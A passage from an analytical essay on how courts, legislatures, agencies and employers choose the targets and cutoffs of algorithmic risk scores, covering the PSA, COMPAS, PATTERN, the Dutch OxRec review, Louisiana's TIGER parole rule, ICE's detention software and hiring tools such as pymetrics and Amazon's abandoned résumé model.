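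The department's definition of violence is much broader than the foundation's. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Violent Offense Codes for PATTERN Risk Assessment* includes murder and kidnapping, but also violations of the federal laws on illegal gun possession, exporting arms without a licence and advocating the overthrow of the government. The PSA's test is whether a person tried to injure someone, and a person can break any of those federal laws without doing so.

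PATTERN doesn't provide a test of Kasy's claim, because the Justice Department holds all the inputs. But it shows that a legislature can force a model's owner to publish and recheck it, even if the legislature doesn't choose what the model predicts.

### Arrests and crimes

An arrest depends on a person committing an offence, or appearing to, and on a police officer noticing and acting. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people on release, and 400 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the offenders, but they arrest only a quarter in the second. The records then show 200 arrests in the first and 100 in the second, so a model that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as twice as dangerous. The distortion is probably worst for minor offences, where officers have the most freedom not to make an arrest. Both the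 PSA's arrest score and COMPAS's general scale count minor offences.

The PSA's questions about a defendant's criminal record count convictions, meaning guilty pleas or findings of guilt, but its target counts arrests. If police arrest a released defendant and a court later acquits him, he still counts as a failure.

Courts also affect what a risk score predicts. A missed hearing counts only if the court issues a warrant, so defendants look more reliable if their judge usually sends a reminder instead. The PSA counts arrests only until the case ends, so arrest rates are higher in slower courts. Someone with a steady 2% chance of arrest each month has about a 6% chance over a three-month case and about a 22% chance over a year-long one, but gets the same PSA score either way.

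For the hospital software described earlier, researchers had records of both cost and illness for the same patients, so they could change the target from cost to illness and measure how the racial gap shrank. Courts have no equivalent record of who actually committed crimes, so researchers can only compare one official record with another. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports some of these comparisons. In a Michigan pilot with 561 people, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.72 depending on the outcome. Two larger Michigan studies counted convictions instead of arrests. For 25,347 people leaving prison, the AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.72, close to the 0.71 to 0.74 in a study of 2,328 people on probation in New York.

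That is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but it is little evidence about racial bias, since the hospital software was accurate too. To find out whether arrests exaggerate a racial gap in COMPAS scores, someone would have to refit the model on convictions and compare who gets flagged. Convictions also begin with an arrest, so the comparison would probably understate the problem.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

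The best-known criticism of any risk score is *Machine Bias*, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Its reporters compared the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 with any new charges those people faced in the following two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants who did not face new charges, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low-risk label.

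Northpointe had already faced a similar complaint in a 2008 study by Fass and colleagues, which found that accuracy varied by ethnicity. In its 2012 guide, the company dismissed the study because only one white person in the sample had reoffended. It couldn't make the same objection to the Broward County data. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias and argues that COMPAS has predictive parity, meaning that among people with a high score, about the same share of each race goes on to reoffend.

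ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because they were measuring different things. ProPublica measured how likely a defendant who will stay out of trouble is to be wrongly flagged, which is what that defendant would want to know. An official reading a flagged file would want to know how likely the flag is to be right, which is what Northpointe measured. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool that predicts imperfectly generally can't treat them equally on both measures. The invented figures below show why.

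| | Group A | Group B, flags equally reliable | Group B, error rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Share of people not rearrested who were flagged | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of people rearrested who were missed | 40% | 40% | 40% |

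In the middle column, flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be rearrested, but among people who will not be rearrested, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged as members of group B. Flagging 240 more people in group B who will not be rearrested removes that difference in the last column, but makes nearly three in four of the group's flags wrong.

Better engineering can't get around this as long as the predictions are imperfect. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of flags that are right, m the share of future rearrests that the tool misses, and f the share of everyone else that it flags. Correct flags make up p(1 − m) of the group and wrong flags (1 − p)f. Since v is correct flags divided by all flags,

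f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

If a tool's flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it misses the same share of people who go on to have the outcome it predicts, it must wrongly flag a larger share of the remaining people in the group where that outcome is more common. The exceptions are a tool whose flags are never wrong and a tool that catches nobody.

Someone has to choose which kind of equality a risk score provides, and for COMPAS it was Northpointe. The company built one scale for all races and defended the kind of equality that such a scale tends to produce. Counties accepted this choice when they bought the product. They could have tried to equalise the error rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but a government body would find that very hard to defend under US constitutional law.

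By default, COMPAS ranks women against other women and men against other men, so "high" means roughly the top 30% of each sex. If women are less likely to be rearrested than men, a high score means a lower chance of rearrest for a woman than for a man. Northpointe defended the principle that the same score should mean the same chance of rearrest across races, but gave it up between the sexes. That choice seems to have caused far less argument.

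Congress made at least part of the choice for PATTERN. The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to look for unwarranted differences in reoffending between demographic groups with the same risk classification. This check is close to Northpointe's test, and it wouldn't detect the problem ProPublica reported.

The two sides never argued about what the score should predict. ProPublica wrote that it had used "the same benchmark" as the creators of COMPAS, so it tested the product fairly on its own terms. But if heavier policing accounts for some of the difference in rearrest rates, it affects every percentage either side calculated. A tool could pass both sides' tests and still penalize people for living in heavily policed areas.

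### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers must use a risk score when they advise courts on suspects and convicted people. For most offences this is OxRec, which estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published a highly critical review of OxRec, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch probation organisations apply them to prisoners, people with other sentences and suspects who haven't been convicted. A 2018 validation found that the estimates were too high for Dutch cases, so the developer lowered them all in the same way but kept the Swedish weights. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. Eleven of the thirteen inputs are also defined differently in the two countries. The Swedish data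 counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children.

One of the original inputs was migration background. The Dutch organisations stopped asking about it, but the formula still needed a value, so everyone gets 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The formula also treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, including people who have one. Neighbourhood and income are still inputs, and the inspectorate warned that these could discriminate indirectly against people with a migration background. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that using them can be justified under strict conditions and that the probation organisations are looking into it.

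The software had also mistakenly swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since its launch in 2018. It used the wrong weight for drug problems too, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectors simulated every combination of answers, with and without the faults they had found in the software and method. The faults put about 21% of results for general reoffending in the wrong risk category, and two-thirds of those were too low. For violent reoffending the figure was about 6%, mainly because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike. The share of real people affected could be different, since some combinations of answers are more common than others.

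Officers could override the score but had little reason to think they should. An internal podcast told them that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

This case is hard to reconcile with the claim that whoever controls the inputs controls the objective. The probation organisations had years of their own case records and could have retrained the model on them, with whatever target they preferred, but they kept the Swedish weights. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether to retrain it, and the inspectors found no clear direction over validation or maintenance.

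The inspectors recommended regular retraining. They also thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the faults couldn't be fixed quickly, although the probation organisations had warned that this would seriously disrupt their work. The organisations have since paused it and plan to bring it back once they have fixed it.

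## How courts and legislatures turn scores into detention, sentences and parole

The foundation that owns the PSA sets its questions and points, but a public body has to decide what happens to a person who scores 5 out of 6. It may do so years after the statisticians have finished, and it can change the consequence later without changing the model.

### Local grids for the Public Safety Assessment

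Courts usually turn PSA scores into action with a grid. The score for missed hearings runs down the side, the score for new arrests runs along the top, and each box contains a level of supervision. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), asks every jurisdiction to draw up its own grid. A local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others fills in the boxes and decides on any exceptions for serious charges. When it starts, the team doesn't know how people with a given score will behave locally, because that becomes clear only after the court has used the tool for a while. In New Orleans, Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the grid as made "specifically for and by" the court's judicial officers and local stakeholders.

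According to APPR's *Promoting Success*, the grid "should never include detention". Whether to jail someone before trial is a legal question that needs a hearing, and the grid applies only after the judge has decided to release the person. Calaveras County, California, follows this rule. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* assigns Level 3 release to people with the highest score for new arrests, who have an estimated 47% chance of staying arrest-free.

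By contrast, New Jersey's *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022), a section of the state's Revised Statutes, puts the courts' administrative director in charge of the programme that scores defendants and makes recommendations. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out the rules in twelve steps and uses the grid only at step 9. Before that, a score of 6 on either scale, or a violence flag combined with a violent current charge, leads to "No Release Recommended". Dozens of charges lead to the same recommendation whatever the scores.

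The 21-year-old woman accused of threatening a witness scored 4 for missed hearings and 5 for new arrests, which puts her at Level 2 on Calaveras County's grid. Under New Jersey's grid, she would have a phone call and a meeting with pretrial staff every other week if no special rule applies to her charge. But if New Jersey counted her charge as violent, she would get the violence flag, and the recommendation would be jail.

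New Jersey's judges wrote most of these rules at first. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court approved automatic "no release" recommendations for 13 weapons offences and for people arrested while charges from two earlier releases were pending. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* traces the changes to talks among the courts' administrators, the Attorney General's office and the Public Defender's office, and to an analysis by the Arnold Foundation.

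In 2022 the legislature itself required a "no release" recommendation for a list of crimes under the Graves Act, which sets mandatory prison terms for gun crimes. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive to judges, explained that such a recommendation may now be enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release, though prosecutors must still prove that nothing short of jail would work. After legislators created two burglary offences in 2024, the courts also added those to the framework, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) told judges to presume an arrest warrant, rather than a summons, for anyone charged with them. None of these changes required a change to the PSA's questions or points.

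The PSA casts doubt on the idea that a tool's owner controls its objective. The foundation owns the PSA, and the organisation that trains courts to use it now advises them to leave detention out of the grid. But New Jersey included it, with the foundation's help.

The framework also implies more than one ratio between the harm of a new offence and the harm of a needless detention. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform*, a set of answers to legislators' questions in 2026, reports that just under 12% of released defendants with the lowest new-arrest score faced new charges over three years, compared with just over 61% of those with the highest. By the formula p > D / (D + F), where D is the harm of a needless detention and F is the harm of a new offence, jailing someone with a 61% chance of new charges makes sense if a new offence is at least 0.64 times as bad as a needless detention.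 At a 12% chance, it makes sense only if a new offence is at least 7.3 times as bad.

New Jersey recommends jail for a defendant whose arrest score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is 6, but also for one who scores 1 and faces a machine-gun charge. The risk of a new charge can't explain both recommendations, because the state recommends release for many people who score 4 or 5, and they face new charges more often than people who score 1. Legislators were probably thinking of shootings, which are far worse than a typical new charge but count the same in the arrest score.

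Even when the recommendation is jail, the judge must release the defendant unless the prosecutor asks for detention. In the year to June 2025, police brought 146 charges for the listed gun crimes that made a defendant eligible for detention, and 74 of them, about half, were against defendants whom judges detained. That figure is preliminary, and one defendant can account for several charges. New Jersey Courts reported that judges detained 19.9% of all eligible defendants in the first half of 2025. Judges might have detained gun defendants more often than others even without the 2022 law, and the judiciary told legislators that it knows of no way to measure each amendment's effect.

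The reform as a whole had clearer effects. A one-day count in 2012 found more than 1,500 people in New Jersey's jails because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less. New Jersey Courts has counted fewer than 100 in each of five recent years. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) studied the change for the research organisation MDRC, with money from the PSA's own funder. It found that the number of arrested people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*. But New Jersey largely abandoned money bail on the day it introduced the framework, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the scores.

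Risk scores may matter less than their prominence suggests. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* examined the grids of 29 Indiana counties that use the same risk tool, and found that the grids gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score. If judges follow the grids at the usual rate, the score probably explains only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions. So in those counties, the committees that drew the grids had at least as much influence over who stays in jail as the people who built the tool.

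### A quota in Virginia

When Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime, it also asked a new sentencing commission to see whether a quarter of the nonviolent offenders bound for prison could safely get another punishment, such as probation or a treatment programme. The commission built a points scale from the records of people convicted of drug and property crimes. To match the legislature's target, it then looked for the cutoff that would classify about a quarter of them as safe enough for another punishment.

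Virginia chose what share of people to call "low risk" and set the cutoff to produce that share, whereas the formula for the two errors starts with how bad each mistake is. "Low risk" therefore meant being in the safest quarter of a particular group. If legislators had asked for half, the label would also have covered people with a higher chance of reoffending.

The tool went statewide in 2002 with a cutoff of 35 points. Legislators then asked the commission to look for more candidates, and in 2004 it raised the cutoff to 38. Offenders with 37 points were now considered suitable for diversion, although the evidence about them had not changed. There is a case for this method, because prison places are limited, a legislature is the right body to decide how many to pay for, and ranking people by risk is a reasonable way to allocate a fixed number of alternatives. But nobody had to defend in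 public the relative weight that the cutoff implied for two possible errors, diverting someone who would reoffend and imprisoning someone who would not.

Virginia's judges could ignore the tool's result. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for them.

### Who can use time credits in federal prison

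In the First Step Act, Congress decided how a federal prisoner's PATTERN risk level affects release, but left the Justice Department to set the cutoffs between levels. Prisoners earn ten days of credit for every thirty days of approved programmes or work, or fifteen days if they have stayed at minimum or low risk. Those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier, but those at medium or high risk generally can't use theirs unless a warden makes an exception. At the higher rate, two years of programmes earn a year of credit, the most that the Act allows toward early supervised release. A prisoner rated medium instead of low can therefore start supervised release a year later.

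The department has changed the cutoffs for its risk levels more than once. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Attorney General told prisons to prioritize minimum-risk prisoners for home confinement. Two months later, the journalist Ian MacDougall reported that prison officials had made the minimum level harder to reach without announcing it. Prisoners could therefore lose priority even if their behavior had not changed.

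In 2022 the US Justice Department introduced a corrected version of PATTERN, its tool for predicting reoffending, with new cutoffs. The department's review had found scoring errors and shown that the tool overpredicted reoffending for some racial groups. NPR's Carrie Johnson reported that officials expected the change to let more Black and Hispanic men qualify as minimum or low risk. The tool still predicted the same outcome, but the department used the cutoffs to narrow a racial gap that the model had produced. Changing cutoffs is easier than building a new model, and a later Attorney General could reverse the change just as easily.

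### A rehabilitation score as a gate to parole

Louisiana's corrections department and Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to develop a risk score called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. They intended it to help prisons identify who most needed counselling, therapy and job training. From 2018 the parole board also looked at the scores. In 2021 LSU was still presenting TIGER as good news for prisoners, citing a man who left prison after 44 years partly because of his low score.

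Louisiana's parole law already included a low score as one of several conditions for granting parole by majority vote. In 2024, legislators made it a condition for any parole through Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024). A prisoner now also needs three years without a serious disciplinary offence and a unanimous vote from the panel, according to Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024). The Senate voted 28 to 11 for the bill, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The House followed by 72 to 31, and Governor Jeff Landry signed the bill on 5 March, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024).

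The Act refers to a validated tool that the corrections secretary approves. It doesn't name TIGER or give a probability below which a risk counts as low. The secretary can therefore change who qualifies for parole by approving a different tool.

National experts told ProPublica and the Louisiana outlet Verite News, which investigated the law in 2025, that no other state used risk scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said it was meant to slow "the revolving door" by flooding high-risk prisoners with services. The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, had argued that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones, but the board's caseload fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, according to its own reports.

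Two prisoners with similar drug records and the same moderate rating show what the law changed. Alonzo Allen appeared before the board in 2021. His warden praised his work on his addictions, one board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, had a hearing set for September 2024, but officials cancelled it two months beforehand because of his score. TIGER relies mostly on facts such as age at first arrest and past parole violations, so Alexander can do nothing in prison to lower his score, but federal prisoners can improve parts of their PATTERN score.

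About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores. A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News compared the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
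|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

At the old parole rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. So roughly three-quarters of the drop in releases came from fewer hearings, and the rest from a tougher board, to which Landry has appointed five of the seven members. The score can't account for all the missing hearings, because the disciplinary rule also excludes people and the new conditions applied for only part of the later period. The board's director also notes that a 2017 law had already released many of the easier cases. Even so, the cancelled hearings are direct evidence that the score requirement excludes people whom the board had been willing to consider.

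Under the law, the board can no longer release a prisoner with a moderate score, however good the case, but it can still refuse to release one with a low score.

In 2025 Louisiana legislators made an exception for prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport, allowing them parole without a low score or a clean disciplinary record. That August a special panel considered nine such men for a few minutes each and released all of them into immigration custody. ProPublica found that only one would have been eligible under the ordinary rules. The exception showed that legislators could set the score aside when another goal mattered more to them. It is consistent with protecting the public in Louisiana if deported people don't return, but a prosecutor who supported the policy worried that some would.

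*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a Crime and Justice Institute forecast that the state's wider rollback of parole will double its prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. Much of that would presumably come from a separate 2024 law that ended parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. In Governor Landry's first two years, the prison population rose by about 1,700 from roughly 28,000.

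### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

In 2017 the US immigration agency ICE stopped its risk assessment software from recommending release, according to *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home*, by Rosenberg and Levinson (2018) of Reuters. Since about 2013, ICE officers have entered facts about people they arrest into the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight. Before the change, it could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

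The software still rated people as low risk, but a low rating could no longer lead to a recommendation for release. No legislature voted on the change, and the public learned of it from reporters. Supervisors could still release people on their own judgment, but they seldom did, at least in New York. According to figures the New York Civil Liberties Union published when it sued in 2020, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people with low ratings between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years.

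The software explains at most part of the fall. The new administration had told ICE to detain far more people, and managers would probably have passed the order on to officers even without the edit. The edit matched the software to a goal the agency had already adopted. That fits Kasy's account well, since ICE controlled the tool, the data and the decision.

### Whether overrides return control to the court

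Courts that use risk scores usually point out that a judge has the last word. Kentucky is a good place to test this, because its legislature pushed judges hard. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk score at bail hearings and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, unless the judge gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, followed more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. If judges had always accepted the default, 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but judges released only 29% this way. Releases rose a little at first, as did missed hearings and new crimes, but judges returned to their old habits within a few years.

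Kentucky's judges kept most of the control but did not use it evenly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges under the same law overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Judges in whiter counties also changed their practice more. Stevenson had found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for different trends across regions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Albright measured the first bail decision and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. Albright's result still gives reason to doubt that judges' discretion will correct a biased score.

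A recommendation can influence judges even when they already know everything the score contains. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by around 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a defendant they release commits a violent crime. By the same logic, New Jersey's automatic "no release" recommendations make releasing someone with a gun charge riskier for the judge, who is still formally free to do so.

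Comparisons over time can mislead, because crime, policing and the mix of defendants also change. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial instead. From 2017, whether the judge saw the PSA report at a first hearing depended on whether the case number was odd or even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that the report made little difference overall to bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. They found hints that it made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores, but little change in racial differences.

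Random assignment in the trial also let researchers compare needless detentions, which ordinary court records do not allow. Nobody can count these detentions directly, but the two halves should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new offence if released. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, 700 of whom would commit no new offence. If the judge releases 600 of those 700 with the report and 580 without it, the report has prevented 20 needless detentions. The difference would still be 20 if the true number were 750 rather than 700.

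Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to the Dane County data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The study covers one county and a few decision-makers, so it can't show that judges decide better than checklists everywhere, but it is evidence against assuming that every override is a mistake.

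*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences in Virginia for offenders who were eligible for the state's risk assessment tool with sentences for those who weren't, before and after the tool was introduced. The tool led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

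Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised a defendant's Virginia score substantially, but judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences than the score suggested. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing, and the tool had no way to account for blame.

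We can use the formula for the two errors to measure how far apart the objectives are. Suppose a judge spares a young man with a 50% chance of reoffending but imprisons an older man with a 30% chance. Sparing the young man makes sense only if his reoffending would be no worse than imprisoning him needlessly, but imprisoning the older man makes sense only if his reoffending would be at least 2.3 times as bad as needless imprisonment. No single weighting of the two errors fits both decisions. Either the judge has misjudged the risks, or the judge thinks that prison harms young people more or that they deserve less of it.

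Researchers who assume that judges care only about future crime will count deliberate leniency as a prediction error. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm deciding bail in New York City could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies overstate how badly judges predict, because some apparent errors are deliberate leniency. This objection is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because a defendant awaiting trial has not been found guilty and the degree of blame should therefore matter less. Some of the errors in New York may well have been real.

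## How employers and vendors define a good applicant

Most criminal risk scores predict arrests, because police and courts record them. Employers have no equally obvious event to predict. A good employee might be someone who sells a lot, pleases a manager or stays for years, and these are often different people. Anyone who builds a model to screen applicants has to choose one of these definitions, find past examples to train the model on, and decide how many applicants advance.

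### What counts as success

A call centre might have these records on three past employees (the figures are invented):

| Employee | Manager's rating | Problems solved per day | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 out of 5 | 38 | 8 months |
| Ben | 3 out of 5 | 52 | 14 months |
| Carla | 4 out of 5 | 41 | 6 years |

A model trained on ratings will favor applicants like Ana, one trained on output will favor applicants like Ben, and one trained on time in the job will favor applicants like Carla.

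All of these targets have problems. Managers may rate minority staff unfairly, and a model trained on those ratings will reproduce the unfairness. Long service is worth money to an employer that spends a lot on recruitment and training, but some people stay in a bad job because nobody else will hire them. A model that predicts long service may therefore favour applicants with the fewest alternatives. An employer can also train the model on its own past hiring decisions instead of job performance, so the model learns to imitate the recruiters.

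An employer that supplies the data usually chooses what the model predicts. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold screening tests. Eight built models from data on the client's own staff, and vendors generally let clients choose to predict performance reviews, sales, length of employment or something else. But many employers keep poor records of performance, so a client may have to use whatever it has recorded, much like the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed. Its files also lack outcomes for applicants it rejected, just as the PSA's developers could learn only from defendants who had spent time on release.

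Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known case of a model learning bias from past applications. The company began work in 2014 on software that would give applicants one to five stars, according to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). A team of about a dozen people built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

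Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but it couldn't be sure they wouldn't use other terms as substitutes. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Amazon owned the data and employed the engineers, so by Kasy's account it should have controlled the objective. It could still cancel the project, but the models optimized for something nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted. A company that owns the inputs can pick any target it has records for, but those records may not measure what it cares about.

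An employer's hiring specialists can have some influence over how a system defines a good applicant, even when its developers hope to rely on data instead. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed a team that was building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers set out to get the hiring experts "out the loop", in the paper's words, but over two years they alternated between excluding the experts' judgment and including it. That is probably hard to avoid, since somebody who knows the job has to say which records describe good work.

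### One employer's model or a common one

The vendor pymetrics fitted a separate model to each client. Its method is unusually well documented because the company let outside researchers examine its code in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how it worked. A pymetrics analyst asked the client how it judged performance in the job. Employees in that job then played twelve short games derived from psychological studies, and the client supplied data on their job performance. The high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, became the examples of success. For comparison, pymetrics drew other players from its own database to approximate the likely applicants. It trained a model to tell the two groups apart by how they played, then used the model to score applicants on the same games.

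The model compared the client's high performers with the public, not with the client's weaker staff. If everyone at a bank plays more cautiously than the public, whether or not they are good at the job, the model can learn to treat caution as a sign of high performance. Its target was therefore resemblance to people the client had already hired and rated highly.

By default, pymetrics labelled applicants below the 50th percentile "Not Recommended" and those at the 70th or above "Highly Recommended", but it could change both cutoffs for a client. The employer therefore had a large say in the examples and cutoffs, while the vendor chose the games, comparison group and type of model.

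When employers share a common model, the vendor also chooses the target. This suits employers with too few staff to train a model on. Some of the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed sold a ready-made test for a role such as salesperson, or scored applicants on traits such as grit and leadership. A ready-made test can draw on data from far more people than one client employs, but it may fit a particular job badly. Employers have no record of how much grit someone has, so the vendor has to check its scores against another psychological test. As a compromise, a few vendors used fixed traits but had an expert decide which ones mattered for each client's job.

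Applicants are also more likely to be rejected everywhere when employers share a model. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their models are unrelated, someone who applies to all ten has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by every one. If they share one model and one cutoff, the chance is one in two. Real employers fall in between, but the vendor's choice of target matters more as more employers share its model.

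In 2018, LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters aimed to rank candidates by the likelihood of a successful hire, according to Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. However, *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) judged a ranking by how many of its top candidates received a message from a recruiter and replied positively, and the product's key business metric also relied on such replies. A positive reply shows that both sides are interested, but it isn't evidence that the candidate would do the job well. Recruiters controlled who appeared in the list through their search terms, but LinkedIn set the criteria for ranking them.

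### Building in the four-fifths rule

US federal guidelines from 1978 give employers a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the employer may be at legal risk. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer shortlists 120 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. With three more women on the shortlist, the ratio would be exactly 0.8.

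A ratio below 0.8 is not illegal in itself. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is valid, meaning that it measures something that matters in the job, and that the business needs it. The applicant can still win by pointing to another test that would have worked about as well with a smaller gap between groups. US law holds employers responsible for the tests they use, although the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* raised the question of whether vendors are also responsible. Employers therefore want tools that keep them out of court, and vendors have a strong reason to supply them.

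In mathematical terms, the vendor looks for the model with the smallest prediction error that also satisfies

(lowest group's pass rate) / (highest group's pass rate) ≥ 0.8.

Raghavan and colleagues found that HireVue, which analysed video interviews, and pymetrics both adjusted their models by trial and error. They built a model, tested it on different groups and, if it failed, removed or gave less weight to the inputs most closely correlated with race or gender before testing again. When pymetrics could find no model that was both accurate and compliant, its analyst might go back to the client and reconsider who counted as a high performer, so the need to comply could change the model's target.

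Ranking each group separately and taking the top 30% of each would be more precise than removing inputs, which also throws away information about who would do well within each group. The US Employment Service once reported scores on a widely used aptitude test as rankings within each ethnic group, but Congress banned the practice in 1991.

So public bodies set both the limit on these models and the rules for meeting it, though they own none of the inputs. This is consistent with Kasy, who expects owners to change an objective when outside pressure makes it against their interest to keep the old one. It also shows that such pressure can work for decades without anyone taking over the data or the computers.

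Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics and tried to get a biased model past its checks by manipulating the data on high performers, but failed every time. The software did not stop an employee from releasing an untested model, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that the company had passed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the case as an example of accountable AI done well.

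That praise applies only to a narrow question. By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and they did not examine whether the games measured anything that matters at work. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four company employees co-authored the paper. The auditors reduced the conflict of interest by taking the money before they delivered their findings and keeping the final say over what they published.

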